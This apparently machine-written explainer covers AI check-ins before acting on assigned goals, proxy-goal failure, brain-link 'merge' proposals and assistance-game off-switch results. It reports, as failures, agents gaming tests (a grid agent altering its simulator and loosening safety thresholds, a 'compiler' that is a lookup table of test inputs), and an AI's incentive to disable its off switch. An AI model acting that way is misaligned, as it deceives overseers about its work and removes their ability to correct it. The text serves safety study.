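# AI systems that check with humans before acting on an assigned goal

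## What an AI check-in is and why assigned goals need one

An AI check-in is a point at which an AI system presents a goal, plan or action to a human and waits for an answer before continuing. Check-ins matter most for AI agents, which are programs that act through email, files, web browsers and payment systems as well as producing text. People give an agent its goal as a sentence or a score, which is nearly always a rough version of what they want. A check-in gives someone a chance to notice the difference while it is still easy to fix.

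Suppose an office manager tells an AI assistant to clear her inbox while she is on leave. The assistant can read, file and delete mail, and it measures its progress by how few unread messages remain. The inbox holds 4,000 old unread messages, including an unanswered complaint and the only copy of a supplier's guarantee. The assistant is about to delete them all, which would bring the count close to zero within seconds.

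The manager here is the *principal*, the person (or people) whose wishes the AI should serve. Her instruction is the *assigned objective*, the goal an AI system receives as an instruction, a reward or a score. The unread count is a *proxy goal*, a measurable stand-in for what she wants. When an AI pursues a proxy hard, it can improve the measure without achieving what the principal wants. Sometimes the assigned objective is itself a proxy, as when a company tells its system to maximise clicks. Here the assistant chose the proxy on its own, and nothing in the manager's wording ruled it out. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a "lossy projection" of the user's intent, which leaves out whatever the user took for granted. The manager never wrote that the guarantee should survive, but a human assistant would have known that without being told.

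### How a proxy comes apart from the goal

At first, the unread count is a good guide, because answering a customer or filing a newsletter lowers it. Then the useful ways of lowering it run out, and the ones that remain do damage. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once somebody aims at it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the training of AI models. The proxy and real quality rise together early on, and then strong optimisation pushes the model towards outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from the literature that the gap between the proxy and real quality comes from the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends, and widens as optimisation pressure increases.

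*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave the argument a mathematical form. In its model, the principal cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the AI could otherwise trade what remained of it for more of something the proxy rewards.

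Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the ranking starts with diversity and well-being at 7 each and the other two at 1 each, the total is 16. Moving attention towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to a peak of 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy score keeps rising past that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The proxy score is then at its highest, but the total is about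 14, lower than at the start.

In the general theorem, optimising any fixed proxy that omits something the principal cares about eventually makes the principal worse off, without limit. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very far. It also requires an AI that optimises indefinitely, whereas an inbox assistant stops when the count hits zero. The theorem therefore shows that optimising an incomplete proxy too hard harms the principal, but it gives little indication of how large the harm would be in ordinary use.

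A principal may not be able to make an assigned goal safe just by writing a better objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) put a lower bound on the information needed to write a safe objective that scores outcomes for a highly capable AI. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective must cover because most will turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. In their example, an agent runs the software of a power grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and an incompetent agent could do neither. The main theorem assumes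 that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is much too pessimistic about real preferences. An extension lets knowledge carry over within clusters of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the information required is still prohibitive. They also prove that a modest proxy objective can do good if the AI's capabilities stay limited, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

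*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, with visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the same features without adding any requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the worst gaps (the 90th percentile) widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. Stronger models showed smaller gaps, though none eliminated them, so some of the gap probably comes from agents failing to make the parts work together rather than from gaming the tests. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on the visible test score.

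Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modeled a human who can step in at regular intervals, look at the state of the world, and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off. If the AI may destroy resources freely, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, the human can do better by choosing the attributes that currently matter most, letting the AI work on them briefly, and then choosing again. Each round brings an improvement, provided that the AI leaves the human free to change its goal and does not change the world faster than the human can react. The AI in this model keeps acting while the human thinks. Probably the simplest argument for check-ins is that an AI that stops and waits does not act during that time, so it already meets part of the speed condition.

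### What counts as a check-in

In a check-in, the AI makes a specific proposal to its principal, or to someone the principal has authorised to answer, before acting on it. The AI may go ahead only if that person says yes. If they don't answer, nothing changes. If they refuse, the AI may not do what they refused, but it may revise the proposal and ask again, or drop it.

The word "definite" matters here. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a "commitment pause", in which the agent gets everything ready, states exactly what it will do and what will change, and asks for explicit approval. The paper contrasts this with the generic "are you sure" box. The manager could make an informed decision about "permanently delete 4,000 unread messages, some of them from suppliers", but not about "proceed with clean-up?" The commitment pause is one form of what the paper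 calls informed abstention, a pause that blocks the agent's next action and names what is missing. Not every such pause is a check-in. When an agent cannot tell whether its last step worked, the paper recommends that it first run one limited test itself and turn to a human only if that fails.

Engineers usually advise having the agent ask before it does anything irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts approval gates before sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. On long tasks, the agent can pause, notify the human by email and resume once the approval arrives. The definition allows it to do unrelated work while it waits.

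*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) gives the clearest example of how a check-in handles silence and refusal. It describes a laboratory agent that designs experiments and runs them on an instrument. Before a series of experiments, the agent shows the operator a panel with the samples it may use, the objective it derived from the operator's message, the budget and the method. Nothing can reach the instrument until the operator clicks "Approve". "Deny" leaves the plan as a draft, which the agent can revise and submit again. The agent should resubmit with some restraint, because sending the same plan until a tired operator clicks "Approve" follows the procedure but defeats its purpose.

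### Four things a human can confirm

A human can confirm the goal itself, the AI's interpretation of it, the plan, or a single action. In the inbox example, each of these checks would catch a different mistake.

| What the human confirms | What the assistant would ask | The mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The goal itself | Is an emptier inbox what you need? | She wants to stop missing customers' messages, and an empty inbox will not achieve that |
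| The AI's reading of the goal | Does "clear" mean as few unread messages as possible? | She meant answered and filed |
| The plan | May I file everything over a year old without a reply? | The complaint is fourteen months old and still open |
| The single action | Shall I delete these 4,000 messages for good? | The agreed plan was to file them, and this command deletes them |

An AI can confirm its reading of an instruction, to check that it understood what was asked, and it can confirm the goal, to check that doing what was asked would get the principal what she wants. The two are easy to confuse. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives the example of an AI whose principal asks it to "maximize company profits". Before doing anything, the AI asks over what period, within what limits on methods, and whether it should flag harm to outsiders. A principal who hears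 those questions may well realise that profit was not quite what she wanted.

An agent can understand a request perfectly and still write a plan that won't work. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use coding agents. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had recorded deep in its wiki. Reviewing a plan can also reveal that the agent misread the request, which would otherwise become clear only in the finished code.

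Approving one of the four does not approve the others. The laboratory panel combines the AI's reading of the goal with its plan, and one click approves both, so an operator who studies the budget but skims the objective has still approved the objective. After that, the system checks each step against the approved limits and does not ask again. Asking about all four every time would make most assistants useless. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an account of the rules it sets for its models, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while keeping side effects under control.

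### Questions, reviews and off switches

Several common arrangements look like check-ins but don't stop the work. An assistant might ask the manager whether she wants to keep her newsletters, then go on deleting before she has read the question. That is a clarifying question, which is useful if she is at her desk. Phrasing a message as a question doesn't make it a check-in. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal AI agents, a request for permission to use a tool and a question the agent raises itself both stop the work until the user responds, so both are check-ins. The first is a *permission prompt*, a request for the human to approve or refuse one action.

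A check-in requires the user to confirm the agent's plan, not just see it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. When the user is a "consultant", the agent submits its plan for review and changes it on request. When the user is an "approver", the agent displays its plan for transparency but starts work without waiting for the user to confirm it, and comes back only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action.

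In review after the fact, the AI acts first and a human checks the result later. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, distinguishes systems that cannot take further action without the user's confirmation from systems whose automatic decisions the user can correct or override later. Later correction works well for a message in the wrong folder, but it cannot restore a guarantee that no longer exists.

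An off switch relies on the human to notice a problem and stop the AI in time. At the top of the scale that Feng and colleagues propose, the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency switch. The manager, who is on leave, could save her mail with such a switch only if she were watching, understood what she saw and reached the switch within seconds.

### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant deletes 500 messages and then asks about the other 3,500. This is a check-in about the 3,500 but only a report about the 500. The manager's answer may already be less useful, because an early irreversible step narrows the corrections she can still make. Potham and Harms describe a case with lower stakes, in which an AI told to draw cats mentions as it starts that it will use up art supplies and would welcome a cheaper method. They count this as good conduct, and it surely is when only art supplies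 are at stake, but an AI that asks while it works has not checked in about whether to start.

The definition is harder to apply when the person cannot judge the answer. Five of the ten people whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or meant to inspect the result. These were formally check-ins, since the agent asked, waited and got a yes. It seems better to keep the word for the procedure and admit that a person can complete it without judging the plan. Feng and colleagues point out that involving users may even introduce errors when they cannot understand the material. Asking a different question sometimes helps. The manager may be unable to assess a search filter written in code, but she can look at twenty of the messages it would delete.

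An assistant that writes, "I will delete these on Friday unless I hear from you," does not meet the definition, because the manager can veto the deletion only if the message reaches her in time. Potham and Harms approve of something similar when their imagined AI announces that it is learning English and will stop, and try to forget, if told that this is a mistake, but little is lost there if nobody replies. Acting on consent given in advance is different from treating silence as approval. The laboratory agent can run its fortieth experiment without hearing from the operator because the operator approved the series, its budget and its limits before the first one began.

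## Linking AI to brains, and why asking is proposed instead

A *brain-computer interface* is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Researchers have mostly used these devices to help people who cannot move or speak. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have argued that people should also use them to merge with AI, so that it neither leaves them behind nor turns against them. A check-in keeps the human and the AI separate, whereas on Musk's view a close enough brain link would make the AI part of the person, leaving no separate party to ask.

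### The case for a brain link

Musk gave his fullest account in 2017 to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk expects AI to far surpass human intelligence, after which people may be unable to control it. People are slow to tell a machine what they want, "moving two thumbs very slowly" on a phone, and he expects a much faster AI to give up on them and act independently. He argues that the more separate the AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people, and that a fast enough link between brains and AI would end the separation.

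The argument also depends on the human part of the combination staying in charge, which Musk supports with an analogy. The limbic system is an old part of the brain involved in hunger, fear and other urges, while the newer cortex does most of the reasoning. The cortex is usually described as the more intelligent of the two, but as spending much of its effort satisfying the limbic system's urges. Musk says that, with a tight enough link, AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex does to the limbic system. Urban adds that people say "I'm hungry", never "my limbic system is hungry", and that a linked AI might likewise come to feel like part of oneself.

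Musk imagines billions of people with such links, so that AI would act on the combined will of much of humanity. He wants these links to arrive before superintelligent AI gets far ahead. When Urban pointed out that people would still think much more slowly than computers, Musk agreed that a link would not solve everything, but called it "directionally correct".

In *Elon Musk wants to merge humans with AI*, a Vox article, Samuel (2023) quotes Musk as saying that a fast interface between brains and AI "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is whether AI does what people want, and the usefulness problem is whether people have anything left to contribute. At a 2019 Neuralink presentation reported by Verdict, Musk said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a link would let them "go along for the ride".

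In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues for merging as a way to avoid conflict and hardly mentions bandwidth. He says two species will fight if both want something only one can have, in this case dominance of the planet. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He uses the term loosely, to cover both plugging electrodes into the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and he thinks phones and social media feeds have already begun the process. But a person and a friendly chatbot may still want different things, so that kind of merge doesn't resolve the conflict.

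### What companies are building in 2026

Nobody has built the link that Musk described. In January 2026 Neuralink had 21 trial participants, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push*, and its implants let people control computers and robotic limbs. Engineers measure the speed of such control in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Speech implants have also advanced. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, used his implant independently every day for two years.

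Altman is a co-founder of Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* says the size of OpenAI's share is unknown. Merge plans to detect neurons' activity with ultrasound, which reaches much deeper than electrodes, and to add proteins to the neurons to strengthen the signal. Delivering the proteins would presumably require gene therapy, but Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* notes that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough across the brain, and that most of the other technology does not yet exist in a form suitable for a mainstream medical device. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

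OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the company invested because brain interfaces will offer people a more direct way to express intent and a natural way to interact with AI. OpenAI will help Merge with AI models for scientific research, and expects AI to work out what users intend from "limited and noisy signals". The statement does not claim that any of this would make AI safer. Blania's reason is closer to Musk's usefulness problem, since he wants people to have better imaginations and to understand more once very capable AI arrives.

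Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI, distinguishes three ways a brain link might help with AI safety: it could enhance people's own thinking, merge people with AI, or supply data from which AI learns what people want. The pseudonymous writer niplav takes up this distinction in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, probably the most systematic critique of using brain links for AI safety. The obvious weakness of enhancement is that it would speed up the people building dangerous AI as much as those trying to make it safe. Supplying data is the most modest use because it requires only a device that reads the brain. Musk and Altman's safety case depends on merging.

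### Whether slow communication is the problem

In 2019, Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* reported that many AI researchers, who still struggled to get machines to do basic tasks, disagreed with Musk's fears. That objection is much weaker now. But the faster AI improves, the less a brain link helps. If a link makes people twice as good at supervising AI, niplav argues, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, includes similar objections. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, thinks the machine half of a hybrid would so outweigh the biological half that the result would barely differ from a pure AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil supports enhancement but expected it to keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

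Measurements also count against Musk's complaint about thumbs. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

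Typing speed apparently isn't limited by the fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, and a record holder memorized the cube in about 5.5 seconds. That is just under 12 bits per second, in a part of the task that involves very little movement. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about the same rate however many electrodes were used, and that he "could just use a telephone".

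Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's table lists speech at 39 bits per second and reading at 28 to 45. Samuel's account of Musk's fears also puts human communication at 39 bits per second, against a trillion for AI. In a 2024 interview quoted in Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, Musk gave a much lower figure of less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. That average is low mainly because people spend most of the day not communicating, and an implant would not change that.

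The implant company Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in the answer, objects that human movement carries far more information than this. In *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, the company calculates about 465 bits per second for 14 groups of joints, each with ten positions and sampled ten times a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a related point by two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. This is a good reason to build a fast implant for someone who wants to play the piano again, but it does little for Musk's argument, because telling an AI what one wants is deliberate.

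People might still form plans and meanings faster than they can speak or type them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open empirical question but doubts that more electrodes would let much more out. An implant can pick up a word someone is reading silently, a movement she is about to cancel, or a mood she has not noticed, none of which she has chosen to communicate. Jiang argues that a decoded signal counts as the user's message only once she has selected, confirmed and authorised it, which she does at human speed. A brain link used for instructions would therefore need its own check-in with the user.

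Communication may not be what separates people from cleverer systems. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya points out that bonobos see, hear and move at roughly the same rates as humans, but their brains are built differently, and even a perfect Neuralink would not change that.

### Whether the person would stay in charge

Even if the link worked as fast as Musk hopes, the AI could still have its own goals, and niplav finds no clear explanation of how merging would change them. If the human can interfere with what such an AI is trying to do, the AI has a reason to cut the human out of the link. Merging would then be safe only if the AI already shared the person's goals, which is what the link was supposed to achieve.

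niplav also calls the limbic analogy leaky, on the ground that the limbic system is not a smarter optimiser than the cortex with different goals. The objection seems to have the roles reversed, since Musk casts the AI as the cleverer, newer layer, but it survives the correction. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can outlive the other. They are poor evidence about what a far more capable system would do for a slower partner that it did not need.

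A link that writes to the brain carries a danger that a keyboard does not. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes an AI that aims to maximise some measure, such as engagement, and learns to nudge the user's moods or choices to raise it. This is the proxy problem again, except that the AI can now change the person who would have noticed it. The user may believe the resulting choices are her own. niplav observes that people have had a long time to learn to resist persuasion in words, but the brain has no comparable defence against interference with its neurons. A read-only device avoids this particular risk, and Altman seems to lean towards one. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes him as saying "Maybe I want read-only".

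Sotala and Yampolskiy say a hybrid's values could drift even if nobody manipulated it. People might hand over one skill after another to outside modules, and those who did could outcompete those who refused. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not think this drift is inevitable, because an extension that worked like the rest of the brain and grew into it gradually might leave a person's values roughly as they were.

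In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider raises the more basic question of whether a person would survive the merger at all. If chips gradually take over the work of someone's neurons, the result may remember her life and behave as she did. According to some theories of personal identity, she would still have died and been replaced by something similar. According to others, she would survive as long as her memories and ways of thinking continued, though a drastic enough enhancement could interrupt those too. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, so anyone who merges with AI to be safe risks not surviving the process. This worry is about replacing parts of the brain and hardly applies to wearing a headband.

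### Asking as the alternative

Writers on brain links seldom consider asking as an alternative. Samuel, for example, compares Neuralink's implant with gentler implants, such as one that reaches the brain through a blood vessel. niplav comes closest to a direct comparison, remarking that merging "is just faster interaction". A person at a keyboard can do nearly everything that a person with an implant could, including giving feedback in an assistance game, a mathematical model in which the AI must learn what the human wants.

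Check-ins need no surgery, whereas Neuralink's procedure involves drilling through the skull and pushing threads into the brain. This advantage may not last. Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain from outside with ultrasound (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’: Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M*). Another firm, Subsense, also wants to avoid surgery and has taken on Ray Kurzweil as an adviser (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). A more durable advantage of check-ins is that they are available now. Musk wanted the link between brains and AI to exist before very capable AI did, and AI has advanced much faster than implants.

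A check-in is also easier to abandon than a brain implant. A company can rewrite its approval screen in an afternoon, and a user who dislikes it can switch it off without losing anything. Samuel describes a woman with epilepsy who came to feel that her implant was part of her ("It became me"). She had to have it removed after the manufacturer went bankrupt, and later said, "I lost myself." Zheng and Meister mention patients left with retinal implants that no longer work because the makers have gone out of business.

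The strongest argument for asking is that the human's judgement stays separate from the AI. An AI can mislead its principal with a badly worded proposal, but she can take time to consider it or show it to a colleague. Someone whose moods and impulses come partly through a brain link cannot judge the AI's proposals independently in this way.

### How many bits an answer needs

Suppose the inbox assistant offers the office manager eight plans. If she is equally likely to choose any of them, her choice carries three bits, because three yes-or-no questions can single out one option in eight. At 10 bits per second, conveying that choice takes about a third of a second, and she can do it by pressing a number key. The answer to a permission prompt carries at most one bit. If she approves nine prompts in ten, each answer carries only about half a bit on average, because the assistant could usually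 have guessed it.

Reading the plans takes far longer. If each plan is 100 words long, she has to read about 4,000 characters, or 4,000 bits. At Zheng and Meister's reading speeds, this takes between one and a half and two and a half minutes, not counting time to think. An implant that sent her answer instantly would save less than 0.5% of that time.

A faster link between brain and AI would matter more if a user had to convey her whole goal in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggested that a safe objective for a coding agent might need terabytes of information for each outcome it covers. At 10 bits per second, conveying a single terabyte would take about 25,000 years. A link a thousand times faster would cut that to 25 years, which is still too long to be practical. A check-in avoids this problem because the AI draws up the options and the human supplies only the information needed to choose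 between them.

The manager's answer is so short only because the assistant has already reduced the options to eight plans. If all eight delete the supplier's guarantee, she cannot keep it by choosing any of them. She can reply "none of these" and explain what she wants, but a fifty-word explanation is about 250 bits, or nearly half a minute of very fast typing. A careless answer is also as short as a careful one, so the bit count doesn't show whether she understood the plans.

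This calculation also covers only one question. An AI that faced a thousand such choices every second, and asked her about each, would need 3,000 bits per second from her, about three hundred times what she can supply. A brain link would not solve this because she would still have to make the choices, so the AI has to ask about fewer things.

### What asking leaves unsolved

People can still fall behind an AI that asks before it acts. niplav argues that once AI is better than people at most of a task, the human becomes the slow part of any human-AI pair, and systems without a human may outcompete the pair. niplav makes this argument about brain links, but it applies at least as strongly to check-ins, which stop the work. In Musk's terms, asking addresses the control problem but not the usefulness problem. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep a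 collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines. If that is right, check-ins could protect individual decisions for years while people understood less and less of what they were deciding about.

Brain data might also convey wishes that people cannot put into words. Companies commonly train AI models on people's ratings of their outputs, but ratings summarize reactions crudely. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording activity in the brain regions that handle value while a person judges an output, then using signs of reward and confidence to supplement the rating. These signals vary continuously, so they could distinguish between two outputs that both got a thumbs-up. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) tried something similar with a running model, using scalp sensors to adapt its output to the user's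 reactions. Mental images are also hard to put into words, and Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) suggests that the main benefit of extra bandwidth would be sharing them, rather than speeding up speech.

This is the best argument for a brain link, and it requires only a device that reads brain signals. But those signals are hard to interpret. niplav doubts that the brain keeps a clear record of what a person ultimately wants, separate from habits and from things they want only as a means to something else. Jiang adds that software may detect a preference before it has become a position the person is willing to express.

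Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, shows how easily a reaction could become an instruction. Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals into text. She imagines a morning at work in 2027, wearing a headband that sends her thoughts to a coding agent every ten seconds. While making coffee, she briefly recalls what she wants to tell a job candidate at lunch the next day, and the agent starts updating a chart for the lunch. Without the headband, she writes, an AI is like a powerful alien that "isn't sure what I want". She calls this a human-in-the-loop future, but in her example the human only supplies signals, and the agent doesn't ask her before it starts on the chart.

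A mistaken chart does no harm. But if the office manager wore the same headband, it would easily detect her strong, sincere irritation at the sight of 4,000 unread messages, and an assistant that took that irritation for an instruction would delete the guarantee. An assistant could instead use the signal as a reason to ask her which messages were bothering her.

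## Assistance games: why an uncertain AI would want to ask

An assistant built only to lower the unread count has no reason of its own to consult the office manager, because her answer cannot lower the count and might stop the assistant from lowering it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that a machine should instead try to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and treat what people do as evidence about them. An assistant built this way could benefit from asking the manager, because her answer would help it learn what she wants.

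In *AI*, a talk on superhuman machines, Russell (2024) looked for a mathematical problem whose solution would leave people happy however well a machine solved it. Optimising a fixed objective isn't such a problem, since an AI told to prevent climate change might eliminate the people who cause it. Russell wants machines that "know that they don't know what the objective is". Such a machine would treat an instruction like "clear my inbox" as strong evidence about what the manager wants, but would remain uncertain whether she wants to lose the supplier's guarantee.

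### The parts of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) formalised this proposal mathematically. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out which goal would explain someone's behaviour. A robot that adopted the inferred goal as its own might watch someone make coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. The usual method also assumes that people act as though no robot were learning from them, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

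The 2016 paper replaced passive watching with a game between a human and a robot, meaning any AI system. This game is the basic form of what researchers now call an *assistance game*, in which a human and an AI share the human's payoff but only the human knows what it is.

| Part of the game | Symbol | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | Which messages are unread, filed or deleted |
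| The human's actions | Aᴴ | Filing a message, answering a question, refusing a proposal |
| The AI's actions | Aᴿ | Filing, deleting, sending a question, waiting |
| Transition rule | T | How likely each new state is, given the old state and both actions |
| Hidden goal parameter | θ, drawn from a set Θ | What the manager cares about, such as whether old supplier mail matters |
| Shared payoff | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | How good the result is for her |
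| Starting probabilities | P₀ | How likely each state and each θ is before play begins |
| Discount factor | γ, from 0 to 1 | How much a later payoff counts compared with an immediate one |

The game starts in a random state with a random value of θ. The manager sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. At each step, both players act, see each other's action and receive the same payoff. The world then moves to a new state. An optimal pair of strategies maximises the expected total discounted payoff.

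The assistant's *belief* assigns a probability to every possible θ. Each time the manager acts, the assistant multiplies the probability of each θ by the chance that she would have acted that way if that θ were her goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that supplier mail matters to her, then sees her file a supplier's invoice by hand. If she would do that 80% of the time when such mail matters and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the probability that it matters rises to 80%.

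Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal assistant can choose its actions using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at either. Their proof converts the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. That problem is still hard, but much easier than planning for two players who each keep gathering private information.

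### Why a question can be a good move

The definition treats a question as just another action the AI may take, with no bonus for asking, teaching or learning. Sending the manager a message doesn't change the inbox, so it brings no immediate reward. It brings a reward later if her answer leads the assistant to do something better than it would otherwise have done. A designer therefore doesn't have to add a rule about asking, provided that the AI is able to send questions and looks far enough ahead to count the benefit of the answers. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) lists an incentive to "ask questions first" among the properties of optimal solutions.

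The human has a matching incentive to show the AI what she wants, because a better-informed AI is more helpful to her. According to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), this is why the game's original name included the word "cooperative".

An example in the 2016 paper shows how strong the incentive can be. A human makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which leaves her about 4 better off over both turns.

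### Deriving the off-switch result

The case for asking is easiest to see in a much smaller game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI with one possible action. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Waiting is a check-in, and accepting the human's decision is *deference*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP that the model allows the AI to bypass the human because the model is meant to measure the AI's incentive not to.

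Let U be the human's payoff from the action. She knows U, while the AI has only a belief about it, in the form of probabilities. The payoff from switching off is set at 0, so a positive U means that the action is better for her than nothing, and a negative U means that it is worse. The AI's three moves then have these expected payoffs:

- If the AI acts at once, the payoff is U, whatever U turns out to be. The expected payoff is E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by the AI's probabilities.
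- If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0.
- If it waits, a rational and informed human approves when U is zero or more and refuses when U is negative. The payoff is therefore whichever is larger, U or 0, and the expected payoff is E[max(U, 0)].

For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Both comparisons still hold after averaging over the AI's probabilities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0, which means waiting is never worse than acting or switching off.

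Waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off if the AI thinks that U might be positive and might be negative. It beats acting because the human would block the action if it were harmful, and it beats switching off because she would approve the action if it were beneficial. This holds even if the AI is very confident that the action is good.

The gain from waiting is E[max(U, 0)] minus the larger of E[U] and 0. If the AI would otherwise have acted, the gain is the expected harm that a refusal would prevent. If it would otherwise have switched off, the gain is the expected benefit that an approval would allow. The gain is always the smaller of these two amounts.

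The result depends on the human's choice being connected to U. If a coin toss decided whether the AI could go ahead, waiting would be worth half of E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lightning, which might switch a robot off but carries no information about whether its plan was good.

An AI that takes its objective as settled has no use for that information. Unless the human is perfectly rational, the AI has an incentive to disable its off switch, because her mistakes could only interfere with its objective. It doesn't need a survival instinct to have this incentive. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and being switched off would likewise stop the AI from achieving its objective.

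### The inbox in numbers

Suppose the inbox assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that all 4,000 messages are junk, in which case deleting them is worth +10 to the manager. It thinks there is a 10% chance that something like the guarantee is among them, in which case deleting them is worth −50. Leaving the messages alone is worth 0.

Deleting at once has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. If the assistant asks, the manager approves in the good case and refuses in the bad one, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Asking therefore adds 5 points, which is the 50-point loss that a refusal would prevent multiplied by the one-in-ten chance that she needs to refuse.

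An assistant with the same doubts but no way to ask would delete the messages, because 4 is more than 0, just as it would if it were certain the deletion was worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that any AI that cannot learn more about its objective behaves this way, since it can replace all its uncertainty with an average. The assistant's doubts therefore protect the guarantee only when it can do something to resolve them.

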